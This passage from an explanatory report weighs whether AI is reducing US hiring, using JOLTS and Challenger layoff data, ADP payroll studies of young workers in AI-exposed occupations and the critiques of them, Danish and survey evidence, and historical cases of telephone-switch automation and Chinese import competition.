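National totals don't separate the effects of AI from these other causes, but JOLTS also reports figures by industry, which allows a crude comparison between work that AI can do and other work. Many of the office jobs most exposed to AI are in information, finance and insurance, and professional and business services.

In June 2026 those three industries made 1.29 million hires, slightly more than in July 2025, and all other employers also made slightly more. In July 2026 the three industries made 1.06 million, 16 percent fewer than a year earlier, while all other employers made 1 percent more. The July figures alone would suggest that AI was reducing hiring, but the gap appeared within a month, far too quickly for a technology that companies adopt over years.

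A longer average would reduce the noise, but JOLTS would still have no breakdown by occupation or age. Professional and business services includes cleaners and temporary workers as well as lawyers and programmers, and a hospital employs medical coders alongside nurses. A fall in the hiring of junior programmers therefore won't show up in the data if hiring of other staff makes up for it. Payroll records, which follow individual workers, are better suited to detecting such a fall.

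### What the Challenger count includes

Challenger, Gray & Christmas publishes the best-known count of layoff announcements. Employers pay the firm to help dismissed workers find new jobs, so it has some interest in public attention to layoffs, though that would not explain changes in its count. CME Group (2026) describes this as a tally of corporate announcements that draws on mass-layoff data from state labour departments, and advises caution because the count mixes cuts due soon with cuts due much later.

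Announced job cuts can differ greatly in timing. The federal WARN law requires larger employers to give notice of mass layoffs. *List of companies laying off employees in December* (Blake, 2026) includes notices from Dreyer's Grand Ice Cream covering 2,346 workers, with dates of 19 and 20 December. Procter & Gamble announced in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, but four years of hiring and departures could change that cut a good deal.

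Employers announced 692,510 cuts from January to November 2026, according to Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*. That was 41 percent fewer than in the same months of 2025, which sounds like a dramatic improvement. But 2025 was an unusual year, because the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) was cutting the federal workforce and its contracts. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025) attributed 293,753 cuts directly to DOGE and another 20,976 to the loss of federal funding elsewhere. Taking both out of the 2025 total gives:

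1,170,821 − 293,753 − 20,976 = 856,092

The 2026 total is 19 percent below that, but it still includes some government cuts. Removing the whole government sector from both years gives a fall of about 23 percent. Announced layoffs outside government therefore fell by roughly a fifth, about half the headline decline, which is still consistent with the "low-fire" half of Crosby's phrase.

Hiring plans rose 36 percent, to 678,188. About 72 percent of them are for seasonal jobs, and Andy Challenger said most come from a handful of large employers. Excluding seasonal jobs, planned hires rose by just over half, from 125,000 in 2025 to about 191,000 in 2026. The comparison makes 2026 look better than it is, because total hiring plans in 2025 were the lowest since 2010. This year's plans are still 11 percent below those of 2024. They are also very small compared with actual hiring in the United States,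 which is about 5 million people a month.

### Cuts that employers attribute to AI

Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) reports, from Challenger's data, that employers cited AI in 142,393 of the job cuts they announced from January through November 2026, or 21 percent. This figure is consistent with Challenger's earlier publications. Challenger counted 71,683 AI cuts from 2023 through November 2025 in its 2025 report, and 142 more followed that December. Adding the 2026 figure gives 214,218, the running total in the new report.

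The monthly counts are very uneven. By the end of July, the last month before Crosby's talk, employers had cited AI in 112,713 cuts, or about 16,000 a month, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). August and September together added only about 7,400, October added 1,265, and November added 20,992. These swings don't reflect changes in how much work AI can do, because the count depends heavily on when a few large companies publish their plans.

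The mix of companies citing AI for job cuts also changed in November. Technology companies announced 6,949 cuts for all reasons, 44 percent fewer than a year before. Consumer-products companies announced 16,807, their highest monthly total since at least 2012, and insurers announced 5,711, slightly more than their previous record from November 2008. Procter & Gamble and the insurer Allstate named AI among their reasons. Andy Challenger considered this spread beyond technology the important change.

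AI may be driving layoffs, but the evidence is weaker than the totals suggest. Procter & Gamble has its headquarters in Cincinnati, and Ohio's announced cuts jumped from 1,380 in November 2025 to 15,790 this November. If the company's plan to cut jobs accounts for most of the Ohio figure, as seems likely, it could also account for most of the month's AI total. The plan covers manufacturing and distribution, where automation often means robots and scheduling software. Challenger's AI category may therefore include much technology that has little to do with the language models and agents in Crosby's talk.

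### AI cuts beside all layoffs

The AI figure looks large among announced cuts and small among layoffs in general. Spread over 11 months, 142,393 comes to about 12,900 a month. JOLTS recorded between 1.6 and 1.8 million layoffs and discharges in most months of 2026, so, taking 1.7 million as typical:

12,900 ÷ 1,700,000 = 0.0076

That is about 0.8 percent of layoffs. Even in May, when employers cited AI in 38,579 cuts, the share was just over 2 percent.

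The comparison shows only scale, because the two sources count different things. Challenger counts planned cuts, some of which companies will carry out years later or through voluntary departures. JOLTS counts departures that have happened, including many that no company would announce, such as a restaurant letting a waiter go. Challenger's announced cuts amount to less than 4 percent of JOLTS layoffs. AI may have played some part in the other 96 percent, but there is no good reason to assume it caused 21 percent of them too. That would mean about 350,000 AI layoffs a month, which is hard to reconcile with total layoffs near record lows.

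### Why employers' stated reasons are unreliable

A company that has to cut staff can choose among several true or half-true explanations, and AI is one of the more flattering. Investors may take "we are automating" as a promise of higher profits, while "sales are poor" or "we hired too many people" reflects badly on management. Companies that sell AI have another reason to cite it, because replacing their own staff with AI advertises the product.

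Between 2025 and 2026, announced job cuts attributed to AI rose by 160 percent, while all other cuts, excluding the DOGE cuts, fell by almost a third. This could mean that AI became a bigger cause of layoffs as other causes faded. The figures would also fit if companies had started attributing to "AI" some of the cuts they used to attribute to "restructuring" or "economic conditions". Challenger's data can't distinguish between these explanations because it relies on the reasons employers give.

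The phrase "because of AI" is also ambiguous. A company may dismiss people because software now does their work, because it expects software to do it soon, or because it wants to spend the money from their salaries on AI equipment. Only in the first case has AI already replaced workers. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market analytics firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that the labour data did not support talk of AI replacing workers en masse. An employer that attributes layoffs to AI is more credible when it names the tasks AI has taken over and says roughly how many people used to do them.

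Employers also have reasons not to mention AI when they announce layoffs. Saying that software has replaced people can frighten the remaining staff, who may be expected to make the software work, and can draw attention from politicians and unions, so it is safer to call the layoffs "restructuring." Other employers may not know that AI contributed to their layoffs. If a marketing agency loses a client that now writes its own advertisements with AI, the agency will probably blame weak demand for the layoffs that follow.

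The largest omission from layoff announcements is hiring that never takes place. Crosby's explanation depends mostly on junior posts that companies never fill, and companies rarely announce that they have decided not to advertise a post. If AI has lowered the national hires rate by only 0.1 percentage points, employers are making about 160,000 fewer hires a month, 12 times the average monthly number of job cuts they attribute to AI.

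## Payroll studies of whether AI is reducing hiring

The best-known American study of payroll records shows that, since late 2022, employment of people in their early twenties has fallen well behind in the occupations that AI could affect most. The gap comes from weaker hiring, which fits Crosby's account, and it was still widening in June 2026. But it involves a small part of the workforce, and economists disagree about how much of it AI caused.

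### How economists look for an effect of AI

Nobody can observe what American hiring would have been without AI, so economists compare occupations. They start by giving each one an AI exposure score. A widely used score, which Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock published in 2024, rates how susceptible each occupation's tasks are to automation by an LLM. Other scores are based on how people use AI. Anthropic's Economic Index, for example, measures what share of requests to its Claude models relate to each occupation's tasks.

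Researchers then usually sort occupations into five groups, or quintiles, from least to most exposed. Software developers and customer service representatives are in the most exposed quintile, stock clerks are in the second least exposed, and home health aides are in the bottom two.

Researchers then compare how employment in each group changed after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. If employment grew 6 percent in less exposed occupations and 2 percent in exposed ones, the estimated effect of AI is the 4-point difference. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It removes the effect of anything that affects both groups equally, such as a general slowdown.

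The difference measures AI's effect only if employment in the two groups would have grown at the same rate without AI. This is a strong assumption because exposed occupations are mostly office jobs, which tend to require more education and are easier to do from home. Anything else that hurt office employment after 2022 would look like an effect of AI. Researchers can't test the assumption directly, but they can check whether employment in the two groups grew at similar rates before ChatGPT's release.

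Comparing age groups helps rule out falling demand for an occupation, since lower demand for accountants should hurt those aged 45 as well as those aged 23. Comparing workers within the same firm helps rule out problems that affect the whole firm. A bank with bad loans might stop recruiting both junior analysts and security guards, so a difference between the two at that bank must have another cause. But a within-firm comparison doesn't rule out causes that affect only one kind of job.

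### What ADP's payroll records show

Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) published a revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* on 12 August, three days after Crosby's talk. They use records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, whose clients employ more than 26 million people. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They report six findings.

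The first finding is that AI has not displaced workers on a large scale. Between November 2022 and June 2026, total employment in the sample grew about 6 percent, while employment in the quintile most exposed to AI grew about 4 percent.

Second, young workers in exposed occupations have done much worse than those in less exposed ones. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed quintiles of occupations and grew about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed group was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed group. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed quintiles grew about 10 percent.

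Third, the gap has widened since the first version of the study in August 2025. The gap was 13 percent in that version and 16 percent in a November revision, but both figures came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes at each firm. By the simpler measure that the economists now prefer, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025 and 19 percent in June 2026. It had taken 32 months to reach 15 percent, so it grew at roughly the same pace over the next 11 months, even though AI systems improved greatly in that time.

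Fourth, the gap comes from fewer hires, not more departures. Hiring and departure rates have both fallen since 2022 for every age group, as they would in a low-hire, low-fire market. Hiring diverged between the most and least exposed jobs, but departures from the most exposed jobs fell as much as those from the least exposed, or more. If employers were dismissing young workers to make way for AI, departures from the most exposed jobs should have risen, or at least fallen less than elsewhere.

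Weaker hiring can quickly reduce the number of workers aged 22 to 25, because roughly a quarter of them turn 26 each year and employers have to recruit to replace them. A general hiring slump could therefore hurt young workers in AI-exposed jobs most, since many of those jobs require a degree and people enter them at 22 or later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this but find a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree.

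Fifth, the declines are in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. The Anthropic Economic Index distinguishes requests that hand a task to Claude from requests that use it as a collaborator. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation (a measure of how much occupations vary) increase in an occupation's exposure to automation. The effect was about 4 points at ages 26 to 30 and too small to distinguish from zero at 31 to 34. Collaborative use had no clear relationship with employment among young workers and a slightly positive one among workers over 40.

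This is the study's best evidence about how AI might be causing the gap, since a slump in office work would not obviously follow that pattern. One possible reason is that LLMs are good at the kind of knowledge found in textbooks and written procedures, while experienced staff also know things they learned on the job. However, the index covers only the use of one company's models.

Sixth, employers have adjusted the number of workers more than their base pay. Changes in base pay differ little by age or exposure to AI. The records exclude bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs, so they may miss some changes in pay.

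### Why a 19 percent gap doesn't mean 19 percent of jobs destroyed

The 19 percent figure compares two growth rates. Employment of exposed young workers ended at 0.89 times its starting level, and employment of the others at 1.10 times:

0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81

Quite different changes can produce the same gap. Suppose, hypothetically, that employment of less exposed young workers had grown 6 percent and employment of exposed ones had shrunk 14 percent:

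0.86 ÷ 1.06 = 0.81

That is also a 19 percent gap, though exposed occupations would have lost more jobs. The gap would again be 19 percent if employment in exposed occupations had stayed flat while employment in other occupations grew 23 percent.

The gap also grows when people move between the two groups. In November 2022, about 57 of every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in the ADP sample were in the two most exposed quintiles and 43 were in the others. Suppose that AI led 5 of the 57 to take less exposed jobs and that nobody ended up out of work. Exposed employment would fall from 57 to 52, while the rest would rise from 43 to 48:

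(52 ÷ 57) ÷ (48 ÷ 43) = 0.82

This would produce an 18 percent gap with no change in total employment, because each person who moves lowers one side of the comparison and raises the other. The actual figures are fairly close to this example. For every 100 young workers at the start, by June 2026 there were about 51 in exposed occupations and 47 in other occupations, so total employment of the age group had fallen by only about 2 percent.

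People who move into other work can still end up worse off. *Graduating into Disruption*, a Census Bureau working paper from September 2026, compares new graduates by college major. For the graduates most exposed to AI, it finds that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent, partly because they went into lower-paying sectors. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a shop has a job but would reasonably be disappointed with the job market.

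### Interest rates, timing and over-hiring in technology

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, so higher rates could explain a decline that began around that time. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen answered this objection in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (February 2026). Using estimates of how strongly employment in each occupation responds to interest rates, they found that occupations exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI.

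This is a good reply, though the sensitivity estimates have weaknesses. They are based on interest rate changes before 2020, mainly reflect goods-producing industries, and don't distinguish young workers from older ones. Start-ups and software companies that depended on cheap funding might have reacted more strongly in 2022 than the estimates imply. But the gap kept growing after rates peaked, which is hard to explain if rates were the main cause.

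Timing is a more serious problem. Employment of young workers in jobs exposed to AI began falling behind almost as soon as ChatGPT appeared, when few companies could have reorganised around it. AI systems solved only 4.4 percent of the problems in a standard software-engineering test in 2023, and 71.7 percent a year later. The 2023 models had probably not yet replaced many junior programmers.

In their February reply, Brynjolfsson and colleagues largely concede this point. When they compared workers within the same firms, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024, and they concluded that other factors probably caused at least part of the earlier fall. The 19 percent gap is measured from November 2022, so it includes that earlier fall. Even if AI caused all of the widening since the start of 2024, it would account for only part of the gap.

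The within-firm results have also become less certain since February. After the economists improved how they matched job titles to occupations and filled in missing ones, the results still pointed in the same direction but depended more on the choice of sample and method. In August the economists replaced them as the headline figure with a simpler measure, which is easier to understand but does less to rule out other explanations.

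Employment in more and less exposed occupations had also diverged before ChatGPT. Young workers' employment in the most exposed quintile rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, when the pandemic hit in-person work. It has since fallen by about 30 points on the same measure. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic gain, roughly by November 2022. The other 17 took young workers in exposed jobs below their 2018–2019 level, which a return to normal would not explain. Still, the two groups diverged so much in 2020 that one may not be a reliable guide to the other after 2022.

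Over-hiring by technology companies explains less of the result than one might expect. Excluding computer occupations hardly changes the estimate for young workers, and excluding technology firms makes it only slightly smaller. The aftermath of the 2021 hiring boom may have hurt young programmers, but the same pattern appears among other office workers.

### Education, remote work and who is in the sample

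Accounting for education reduces the estimate most. The table compares employment growth between November 2022 and June 2026 for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most and least exposed quintiles at ADP firms with records since 2018. The ranges are approximate 95 percent intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| What the estimate takes into account | Difference in growth (percentage points) | Range |
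|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −18 | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9 | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 | −19 to +3 |

With all three controls, the estimate is less than half its original size and the range includes zero. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates, such as the disruption of their education during the pandemic. But LLMs may be best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. If so, comparing only occupations with similar shares of graduates removes part of AI's real effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the estimates with and without the education control as two ends of a range.

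Some evidence suggests that education isn't the whole explanation. In occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have degrees, young people's employment still fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed. Worse college education can't easily explain the decline in exposed jobs such as office clerk and receptionist, since most people in them don't have degrees.

Lambert and Schindler (2026) used data from online professional profiles and job advertisements and found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent effect of AI. Companies may be reluctant to hire beginners they would have to train over video calls. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could with ADP data and still found that AI exposure predicted fewer junior hires. One study defines "junior" by the seniority of the role and the other by age, which may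 explain part of the disagreement.

The gap is also probably smaller in the whole country than among ADP's clients. The ADP sample contains few very small firms and an unusually large share of exposed occupations. In the ADP data, young workers' employment grew 13 points less in the most exposed quintile than in the least exposed between 2022 and 2024. In the American Community Survey, a large government household survey, the difference was only 2 points, with a margin of error that includes zero.

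The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They disagree about education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows employment growing faster in exposed jobs and ADP shows a small gap the other way. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey may account for some of this. Young people who would once have joined a large company may also have found office work in schools, hospitals or government agencies. If so, ADP's records would show the drop in hiring at large companies but miss the jobs these people found instead.

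### The choice of exposure measure

Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with five other ways of scoring occupations. Young people's employment in the most exposed quintile fell every time, by between 10 and 13 percent depending on the score. The evidence is stronger because the result does not depend on one scoring method.

This is reassuring, but the scores are not independent. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) compares seven of them and finds marked differences, though those from 2021 onward agree more. The newer scores generally rate physical work as having low exposure and investigative, artistic and entrepreneurial work as having high exposure. If something other than AI hurt office work, the damage would look like an effect of AI under most of these scores.

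The scores may also be going out of date. Most of them describe what a chatbot can help with, but AI agents can now carry out long tasks alone. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) tests whether three common scores predict which firms advertised fewer jobs after the release of Claude Code 2.0, a version of Anthropic's programming agent. The relationship was generally insignificant after accounting for industry and firm characteristics. Either agents had little early effect on job advertisements, or scores designed for chatbots are poor at identifying the firms that agents affect.

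### Studies that find little or no effect

The Budget Lab at Yale tracks the labour market with the Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the unemployment rate. An earlier Budget Lab report, which Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* summarises, examined changes in the mix of occupations over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release and found a broadly stable labour market. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), the Budget Lab's 2026 tracking still shows little relationship between AI exposure and total employment. A follow-up by Gimbel, Kendall and Nunn found the same after accounting for underlying differences between exposed and less exposed occupations.

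The Economic Innovation Group, a Washington research organisation, also found no effect on total employment. Its *AI and Jobs* (2025) used five measures of exposure to AI and found similar results with each.

These findings are compatible with the ADP study, which also shows no large effect on total employment. They are less informative about young workers because the Current Population Survey includes too few people of each age in each occupation to measure their employment precisely.

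In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked directly for an effect on young graduates. They used June, July and August 2026 data from the same household survey to compare recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees. Recent graduates' unemployment did not rise significantly relative to either group. Counting those who wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed added nearly two percentage points to their rate, but that broader rate still did not rise significantly in 2026.

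This is evidence against a sudden crisis for the class of 2026, but it doesn't contradict a gap between occupations, because a graduate who takes a job in a less exposed occupation isn't unemployed. This evidence is harder to reconcile with the 5-point fall in employment in the Census Bureau paper, though that figure is only for graduates with the most exposed majors, and an average over all graduates could hide it.

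The most direct challenge comes from Denmark, where researchers can see which workplaces use AI. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software developers, accountants and customer support staff. In late 2024, 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces responded to the latest round. The researchers linked the answers to official records of pay, hours and occupation through December 2024, and compared people and workplaces that had adopted chatbots with those that had not.

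They found no effect on earnings or hours and could rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. Young people's employment had fallen in several exposed occupations in Denmark, as in the United States. But it had fallen no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. The estimates were precise enough to rule out an effect on young workers' share of employment larger than a third of a percentage point at those workplaces, which made up about 43 percent of the total:

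0.43 × 0.33 = 0.14 percentage points

Young workers held about 8 percent of the jobs in these occupations, and their share fell by about 0.6 percentage points. Chatbot adoption could therefore account for at most about a quarter of the fall. An American study that compared only occupations could have attributed the whole decline to AI.

The Danish result is strong evidence about the first two years of chatbots but weaker evidence about 2026. The records end in December 2024, before companies could give agents long tasks, and the American within-firm estimates became significant only that year. Encouraging staff to use a chatbot is also a much smaller change than reorganising a department around AI.

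Comparing firms that have adopted AI with firms that haven't could also miss an effect that matters for Crosby's account. If employers leave junior posts empty because they expect AI to do the work later, firms that haven't yet adopted it may cut hiring as much as firms that have. Humlum and Vestergaard mention such anticipatory hiring freezes, along with changes in the wider economy, as possible explanations for the decline.

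Other studies of individual firms or places disagree. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2026) find that junior employment in American firms falls sharply after they adopt AI, while senior employment hardly changes. They measure adoption by job advertisements that ask for AI skills, which may miss firms whose staff simply use a chatbot. Tucker (2026), at the Census Bureau, finds that hiring of young workers fell in exposed industries after ChatGPT's release, though some of the decline may have started earlier. Johnston and Makridis (2026) use data through 2024 and find that employment rose in more exposed sectors.

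International results are also mixed. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) cites research that found declining employment or hiring of young workers in AI-exposed occupations in Sweden, and a relative fall in online job advertisements for exposed occupations across 110 economies. It also cites studies, including one by the OECD, that found either no distinct decline in junior hiring or no higher unemployment. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, a review of the American research, says that the evidence is inconclusive and that it is premature to claim harm to particular groups.

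Hiring of young people in occupations exposed to AI is weak in ADP's records, Danish registers and Census Bureau data, so the decline is probably real. The evidence on its cause is inconclusive, but AI is a plausible cause of part of it, especially since 2024.

### How much of weak hiring this could explain

Crosby said AI would be a major factor in hiring through 2027. The ADP figures allow a rough estimate of how much it could matter nationally. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4 percent of employment in a similar ADP sample in November 2022, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*. About 57 percent of them were in exposed occupations, where employment growth has since fallen 21 points behind:

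0.074 × 0.57 × 0.21 = 0.009

The shortfall is therefore about 0.9 percent of all jobs in the sample. If the same percentage applied to the roughly 160 million employees in the United States, the shortfall would be about 1.4 million jobs over 43 months, or 33,000 a month. American employers now make roughly 800,000 fewer hires a month than they would at the 2019 rate, so this would explain about 4 percent of the difference.

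The estimate could be too low. Young workers have also been leaving their jobs less often, so the number of missing hires is larger than the number of missing jobs. AI could also be reducing hiring of older workers, or in less exposed occupations, in ways that these comparisons can't detect. On the other hand, the estimate assumes that AI caused the whole gap and that ADP's clients are typical, and both assumptions are doubtful. Even if the true number were five times as large, AI would explain only about a fifth of the weakness in national hiring. AI may well be a major factor for new graduates seeking software jobs, but these studies don't support the same claim about the whole labour market.

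### Whether the gap is still growing, and when it might end

The gap was still growing in June 2026, but recent figures suggest that young workers' problems have spread beyond exposed jobs. The July edition of the dashboard gives annual growth rates for men and women aged 22 to 25:

| | Since November 2022 | Past year |
|---|---|---|
| Women, most exposed quintile | −4.5% | −5.4% |
| Women, least exposed quintile | +1.3% | −3.6% |
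| Men, most exposed quintile | −2.5% | −3.1% |
| Men, least exposed quintile | +2.7% | +1.1% |

Employment in the most exposed jobs has been falling somewhat faster, but growth in the least exposed jobs has weakened even more. For women, the gap between the two growth rates shrank from 5.8 percentage points a year to 1.8. The least exposed quintile has only about 6 percent of the sample's employment, so its figures may be erratic. But if the pattern continues, a growing share of young people's difficulty will be in jobs that AI can barely do, and Crosby's explanation will fit less well.

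None of these studies gives an end date. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) write in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that they don't know whether the patterns will "accelerate, stabilize, or reverse". Brynjolfsson sounded more certain in a June interview with Fortune, headlined *'It's not going away'* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At an event of The Hamilton Project, an economic policy group at Brookings, the economist Jed Kolko concluded that the early research provides only weak signals about the future.

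If the gap kept widening at the pace of the past year, it would reach about 25 percent by the end of 2027. This is an extrapolation, not a forecast. The data contain no sign yet of the turn Crosby expects.

His forecast doesn't require the gap to close, however. Suppose companies settle on having a fifth fewer junior staff in exposed jobs than they would otherwise have had. Once they reached that level, they would have to recruit again to replace people who leave or move up. Hiring would recover, and job growth could return in 2028, even if the lost entry-level positions never did.

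Employment among workers aged 26 to 30 will help show whether the people who missed out on entry-level jobs are catching up, since someone who was 23 in 2023 will be 28 in 2028. In that age group, employment growth in the most exposed quintile is already 5 to 7 points behind the least exposed, depending on the sample, though only the larger figure is statistically significant. If that gap grows over the next two years, a recovery in entry-level hiring in 2028 will mostly help people who are still in college today.

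## How long workers took to adjust to earlier shocks

Crosby expects businesses to get through the turnover and then start hiring again. McLarty replied that workers take a while to retrain. Two well-studied shocks, the automation of telephone switching and the surge in Chinese imports, partly support both views. Jobs came back, or other jobs took their place, but mostly for people just starting out. Many workers who lost the old jobs were still worse off ten years later.

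### Three things that "ease" could mean

The disruption could ease when layoffs stop, when employers resume hiring at a normal rate, or when people who lost jobs or never got a first one find work as good as they would otherwise have had. These can happen years apart. If an insurer that stopped recruiting claims trainees in 2025 starts again in 2028, its hiring will have recovered, but it will probably prefer that year's graduates to someone who has spent three years working in a warehouse.

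Layoffs have little room to fall, since they are already near record lows and employers attribute under 1 percent of them to AI. Crosby's forecast is mainly about hiring, while McLarty was talking about the workers, so both could be right.

### Telephone operators

In 1920, operators connected most American telephone calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Operating a switchboard was one of the most common jobs for young women. Over the next two decades AT&T, which dominated the industry, installed mechanical switches in exchanges serving more than half of the country's network, which let callers with dial telephones connect their own calls.

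AT&T made the change one city at a time, so *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) could compare cities that had switched with similar ones that hadn't. The timing was partly accidental. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in December 1924, but Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, didn't switch until March 1939. The main comparison covers 2,845 cities with up to 100,000 people, 261 of which switched by 1940.

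When a city switched, the number of operators aged 16 to 25 fell by 50 to 80 percent almost at once. That removed about 2 percent of all jobs held by young, white, American-born women, the group AT&T mostly recruited from. Few operators stayed in the job long, so the switch may have closed off an entry-level job for 10 to 15 percent of the women in the worst-affected age groups.

Because women changed their surnames when they married, Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from a genealogy website to trace about 27,000 existing operators from one census to the next. They compared these operators with working women of similar age and background in the same neighbourhoods.

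Ten years later, operators whose city had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators, a drop of about a third. The effect would have been larger if so many women had not left the job anyway. Operators over 25 in those cities, who were more likely to have made a career of it, were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Among operators of all ages who still had a job, the switch made them about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation.

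Feigenbaum and Gross cite an older government survey of displaced operators in two cities. Of 78 operators, 18 were back with the telephone company a year after losing their jobs, and 33 had found work elsewhere. About two-thirds were working, but many had been unemployed for a time and then earned less than before.

Young women who reached working age after the switch did better. Their employment rate did not measurably change, because more of them became secretaries, typists and waitresses. Those aged 21 to 25 often found office work that paid about as well as operating a switchboard. Those aged 16 to 20 more often took restaurant jobs, and the typical pay of the occupations they entered fell by about 2 percent. Most of the extra secretarial jobs were in local industries that had not employed secretaries before.

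The employment rate alone is weaker evidence of a recovery than it looks. Its estimated change was close to zero, but the margin of error was about 0.8 percentage points either way, and the lost operator jobs amounted to only 0.7 points. It is therefore just possible that none of the lost jobs were replaced. The growth in other occupations makes the evidence for a recovery much stronger.

The telephone industry employed 182,000 operators nationwide in 1930 and 153,000 in 1940, a fall of only 16 percent. But the number of young, white, American-born women among them fell from about 108,000 to 42,000. The industry kept many of its experienced operators and recruited far fewer beginners, a pattern similar to the one in ADP's payroll records.

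This history is encouraging for young people who can't get a first job in an exposed occupation today, but it doesn't show how soon they will find other work. The census is taken every ten years, and the main estimates average over cities that had switched recently and cities that had switched long before, so young women might have needed one year to find other work or several. In the cities where the Great Depression hit hardest, their employment did fall after the switch. Other employers can absorb these workers only if they are expanding, so a recession in 2027 would make Crosby's date less likely to hold even if businesses had finished adjusting to AI.

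### Chinese imports

Chinese exports grew rapidly after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and American factories that made furniture, clothing or electronics lost business. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) follows workers and local labour markets from 2000 to 2019. It measures how exposed each area's industries were to the growth in Chinese imports. Imports can also rise because American demand changes, so the paper uses China's exports to eight other rich countries to isolate the part that came from China's own growth.

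The table shows what happened in an area that was one standard deviation more exposed than another. The first three rows give the change in jobs for every 100 working-age residents the area had in 2000.

| | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Share of working-age residents with a job (percentage points) | −1.4 | −1.0 |

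Areas more exposed to imports eventually gained jobs relative to less exposed ones, but only after 2010. The share of their residents with a job stayed lower because the working-age population grew faster than employment, though the 2019 estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. These figures compare areas with one another, so they don't measure any effect imports had on the whole country.

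The jobs recovery also came after the shock had slowed. Import growth from China dropped sharply after 2007, and *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) dates the shock's plateau to 2010. If AI followed the same pattern, a recovery in 2028 would require its effect on hiring to level off before then. In June 2026 the gap in young workers' employment was still widening.

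People who worked in manufacturing in 2000 recovered only partly. In more exposed areas, their employment rate was nearly 1 percentage point lower by 2010 and had mostly recovered by 2019. But by then more of them worked outside manufacturing, often in industries that pay less for similar workers. Among those who started in lower-paying factories, employment had recovered only about half of its decline.

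Bertrand (2021) noted in *Comments and Discussion* that people generally did not move to places with better prospects, although economists had expected many to do so. Manufacturing workers in exposed areas became less likely to take a job elsewhere.

Most of the new jobs went to people who had been children in 2000 and to immigrants taking their first American job, rather than to displaced workers. These new workers were employed in schools, health care, shops and restaurants, usually in lower-paying industries, although young graduates also moved into well-paid service jobs towards the end of the period. McLarty was right that displaced workers adjust slowly, but retraining played a small part in the recovery.

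Autor and colleagues found that the long decline in manufacturing employment in exposed areas came mainly from hiring fewer young men, and much less from existing workers leaving. Manufacturing employment in these areas was still losing ground in 2019, 12 years after import growth slowed. Weak hiring can last a long time because it meets little resistance, since leaving a retiring machinist's job unfilled draws less attention than closing a factory.

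The unemployment rate would have been a poor guide to this adjustment. A conference draft of *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021) reports that unemployment accounted for little of the long-run fall in employment. Many people without jobs had stopped looking for one. Extra spending on unemployment benefits had also disappeared by the mid-2010s. The same caution applies to the low American unemployment rate of November 2026.

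Areas exposed to Chinese imports took about ten years to recover the jobs they had lost. The American evidence that AI reduced hiring within firms becomes reasonably strong only in 2024, less than five years before the end of 2028. Hiring could recover faster this time, since the 2008 recession probably delayed the earlier recovery. But the affected workers had not fully recovered within five years in either earlier case.

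### One shock or a new one every year

Both Crosby and McLarty spoke as if AI were a single shock that businesses or workers eventually get past. If 100 people lost their jobs in one such shock, and half of those still displaced found comparable work each year, only 25 would still be displaced after two years.

Now suppose another 100 people are displaced every year. The table counts the people without comparable work just after each new group arrives.

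| Years since the first group | One group only | A new group of 100 every year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | 150 |
| 2 | 25 | 175 |
| 3 | 13 | 188 |
| 4 | 6 | 194 |
| 5 | 3 | 197 |

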